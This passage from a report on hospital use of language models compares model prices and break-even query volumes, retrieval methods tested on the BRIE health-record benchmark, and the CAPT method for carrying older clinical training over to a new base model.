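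| Model | Input price per million tokens | Cached price per million | Break-even queries, no caching | Break-even queries, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 250,000 | 1.1 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | 500,000 | 2.1 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | 1 million | 4.2 million |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | 20 million | 71 million |

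The last column assumes that the text is always in the cache when a query arrives. At the listed price, cached text lasts five minutes, and storing it costs 25% more than ordinary input. A hospital with 40,000 discharges a year sends a note every 13 minutes on average, so the text would often expire before the next note arrived. The hospital might pay less if it collected each day's notes and sent them through Anthropic's batch service, which halves the price. That would put the break-even point for Opus at one million queries without caching.

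Prices also change quickly, and they sometimes rise. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks model prices, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than its predecessor. But Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 per million input tokens, with a planned rise to $4 on 1 December 2026. That increase would halve the break-even point for a hospital that had based its budget on the launch price.

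The cheapest model may not be good enough. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a test in which models act as the clinician with simulated patients, GPT-5.6 Luna cost about 2 cents per task and succeeded in 7.5% of tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost 20 cents and succeeded in 28.8%. GPT-6 Astra cost more than Opus, at $1.09 per task, but succeeded less often, in 24.3%.

### A living benchmark for hospital records

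Retrieval can also save money when a model would otherwise read very long records. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, using notes from 68 Stanford patients, half of whom had 400 notes or more. Their benchmark, BRIE, has 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, such as which treatments had helped an earlier rash.

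The researchers compared two main ways of supplying the record. One filled the prompt with the most recent notes, up to the model's limit. The other used ordinary vector search to find the 50 passages closest to the question, which kept the input near 50,000 tokens per patient and used 69% fewer tokens on average than filling the prompt. Fact recall is the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. The costs are estimates at June 2026 prices and are higher when the record fills the prompt.

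| Model | Recall, recent notes | Recall, vector search | Cost per question, full prompt | Cost per question, 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.43 | 0.62 | $0.10 | $0.006 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | $0.20 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.68 | 0.71 | $0.06 | $0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.79 | 0.80 | $5.00 | $0.25 |

Vector search raised recall most for two of the cheaper models, Flash Lite and Haiku. It brought Haiku close to Opus's recall with recent notes, at a small fraction of the price. For Opus, vector search barely changed recall, but Cahoon and colleagues estimate that it would cut the cost of running the whole benchmark by 86%.

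They also tested agentic search on the two Claude models. In this method, the model plans its own search, reads some notes and searches again if needed. Recall was 0.71 for Opus and 0.64 for Haiku, lower than with either vector search or recent notes. Agentic search used about 25,000 tokens per question, so it cost about half as much as vector search. But it took an average of four steps with Opus and six with Haiku, and each step adds to the wait. The agents could search only by keyword, so an agent that also has vector search might perform better.

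No method found every fact, and recall was lower for questions that required facts from several hospital visits. Vector search did not narrow that gap, but it did help with old information. When an answer depended on facts more than 180,000 tokens back in the record, recall fell by 0.16 with recent notes but did not fall significantly with vector search.

BRIE could also reduce the cost of repeated testing. A language model wrote the original questions and reference answers, and fifteen physicians checked them, two per question. Cahoon and colleagues then used the same generator to write 1,000 questions about patients admitted in 2026, two years after the latest admissions in the original set. Clinicians did not check these new questions. Qwen 3.5 27B's recall, averaged over four ways of supplying the record, was 0.70 on the new questions and 0.73 on the originals.

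Cahoon and colleagues conclude that the new test is about as hard as the old one. A hospital using the generator to monitor its own system would need to interpret such a drop carefully, because harder questions and a worse system would both lower the score. Some reference answers will also be wrong, since reviewers found only 92% of the original ones consistent with the patient's record. Having clinicians check a sample of each new set would be sensible, and would still take much less time than having them write the questions.

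### Replacing the base model

A LoRA update works only with the base model it was trained on, so a hospital that adopts a new base model has to repeat the fine-tuning. It can reuse its labelled cases but must pay again for computing, revalidation and engineering. In the worked example, that would cost $17,000 on top of the routine updates.

*Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) warns that models can become obsolete within a year. A hospital with its own copy of an open model can keep using it for longer, but competing models keep getting more accurate. With a hosted model, the vendor decides how long each version stays available. Mansuri and colleagues note that vendors retire versions within months, which makes validation a recurring cost.

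Retrieval makes it easier to replace the language model because the documents, cases and index carry over unless the hospital also replaces the embedding model. Staff still have to test the system again and may have to rewrite the prompts.

Moving to a new base model costs much more if the old model also had extra pretraining on clinical text. Me-LLaMA, a family of medical models built on Meta's Llama 2, needed 129 billion tokens of further pretraining on 160 GPUs. Most hospitals could not afford to repeat that for every new base model.

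*Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) proposes Cross-Architecture Proxy Tuning (CAPT), a way to reuse earlier clinical training with a new model. CAPT runs three models together: a new general model, an older clinical model, and the older model as it was before its clinical training. As the new model generates text, CAPT adjusts its scores for possible next words by adding the difference between the two older models' scores, which reflects what clinical training changed.

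For each token, CAPT takes the new model's 20 most likely candidates and scores them by

score = log p_new + α · (log p_clinical − log p_old)

where p_new, p_clinical and p_old are the probabilities that the three models give the candidate. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and Ronaghi and colleagues used α = 1. If the models divide words into tokens differently, CAPT converts each candidate to text and finds the matching token in the older models' vocabulary.

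In one example, the models wrote a care plan after surgery on a blood vessel graft in the forearm. The new model's top choice was to monitor "cardiac" symptoms, but CAPT changed this to "perfusion", or blood flow, which is more relevant to the graft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the new model gives "cardiac" a probability of 0.30 and "perfusion" 0.20, and that clinical training had halved the older model's probability for "cardiac" and doubled it for "perfusion". With α = 1, the formula amounts to multiplying the new model's probabilities by these ratios, which gives 0.15 for "cardiac" and 0.40 for "perfusion", so CAPT chooses "perfusion".

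The researchers combined Qwen3-30B with a 13-billion-parameter Me-LLaMA model and tested the combination on six clinical tasks, using two measures for each. CAPT beat Qwen alone on eight of the 12 measures. For treatment plans after procedures, the share of outputs that an automatic checker rated free of risk rose from 63% to 71%. For summaries of radiology reports, it fell from 65% to 57%. With only 100 or 200 test cases per task, some of these differences could be due to chance.

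CAPT avoids training the new model but needs more computation in use, because all three models have to process every prompt. Ronaghi and colleagues saw no significant increase in waiting time, but the extra models need more memory. The method also requires access to the new model's token probabilities, which some hosted services do not provide.

CAPT transfers what the older model learned in its period and adds no newer clinical data. Ronaghi and colleagues found that it mainly changed how the new model expressed clinical decisions and had little effect on its choice of diagnostic terms. They did not test it on later patients or on risk prediction. A hospital that changes base models could use CAPT to keep some benefit from an old clinical model, but not to track a change in readmission risk.
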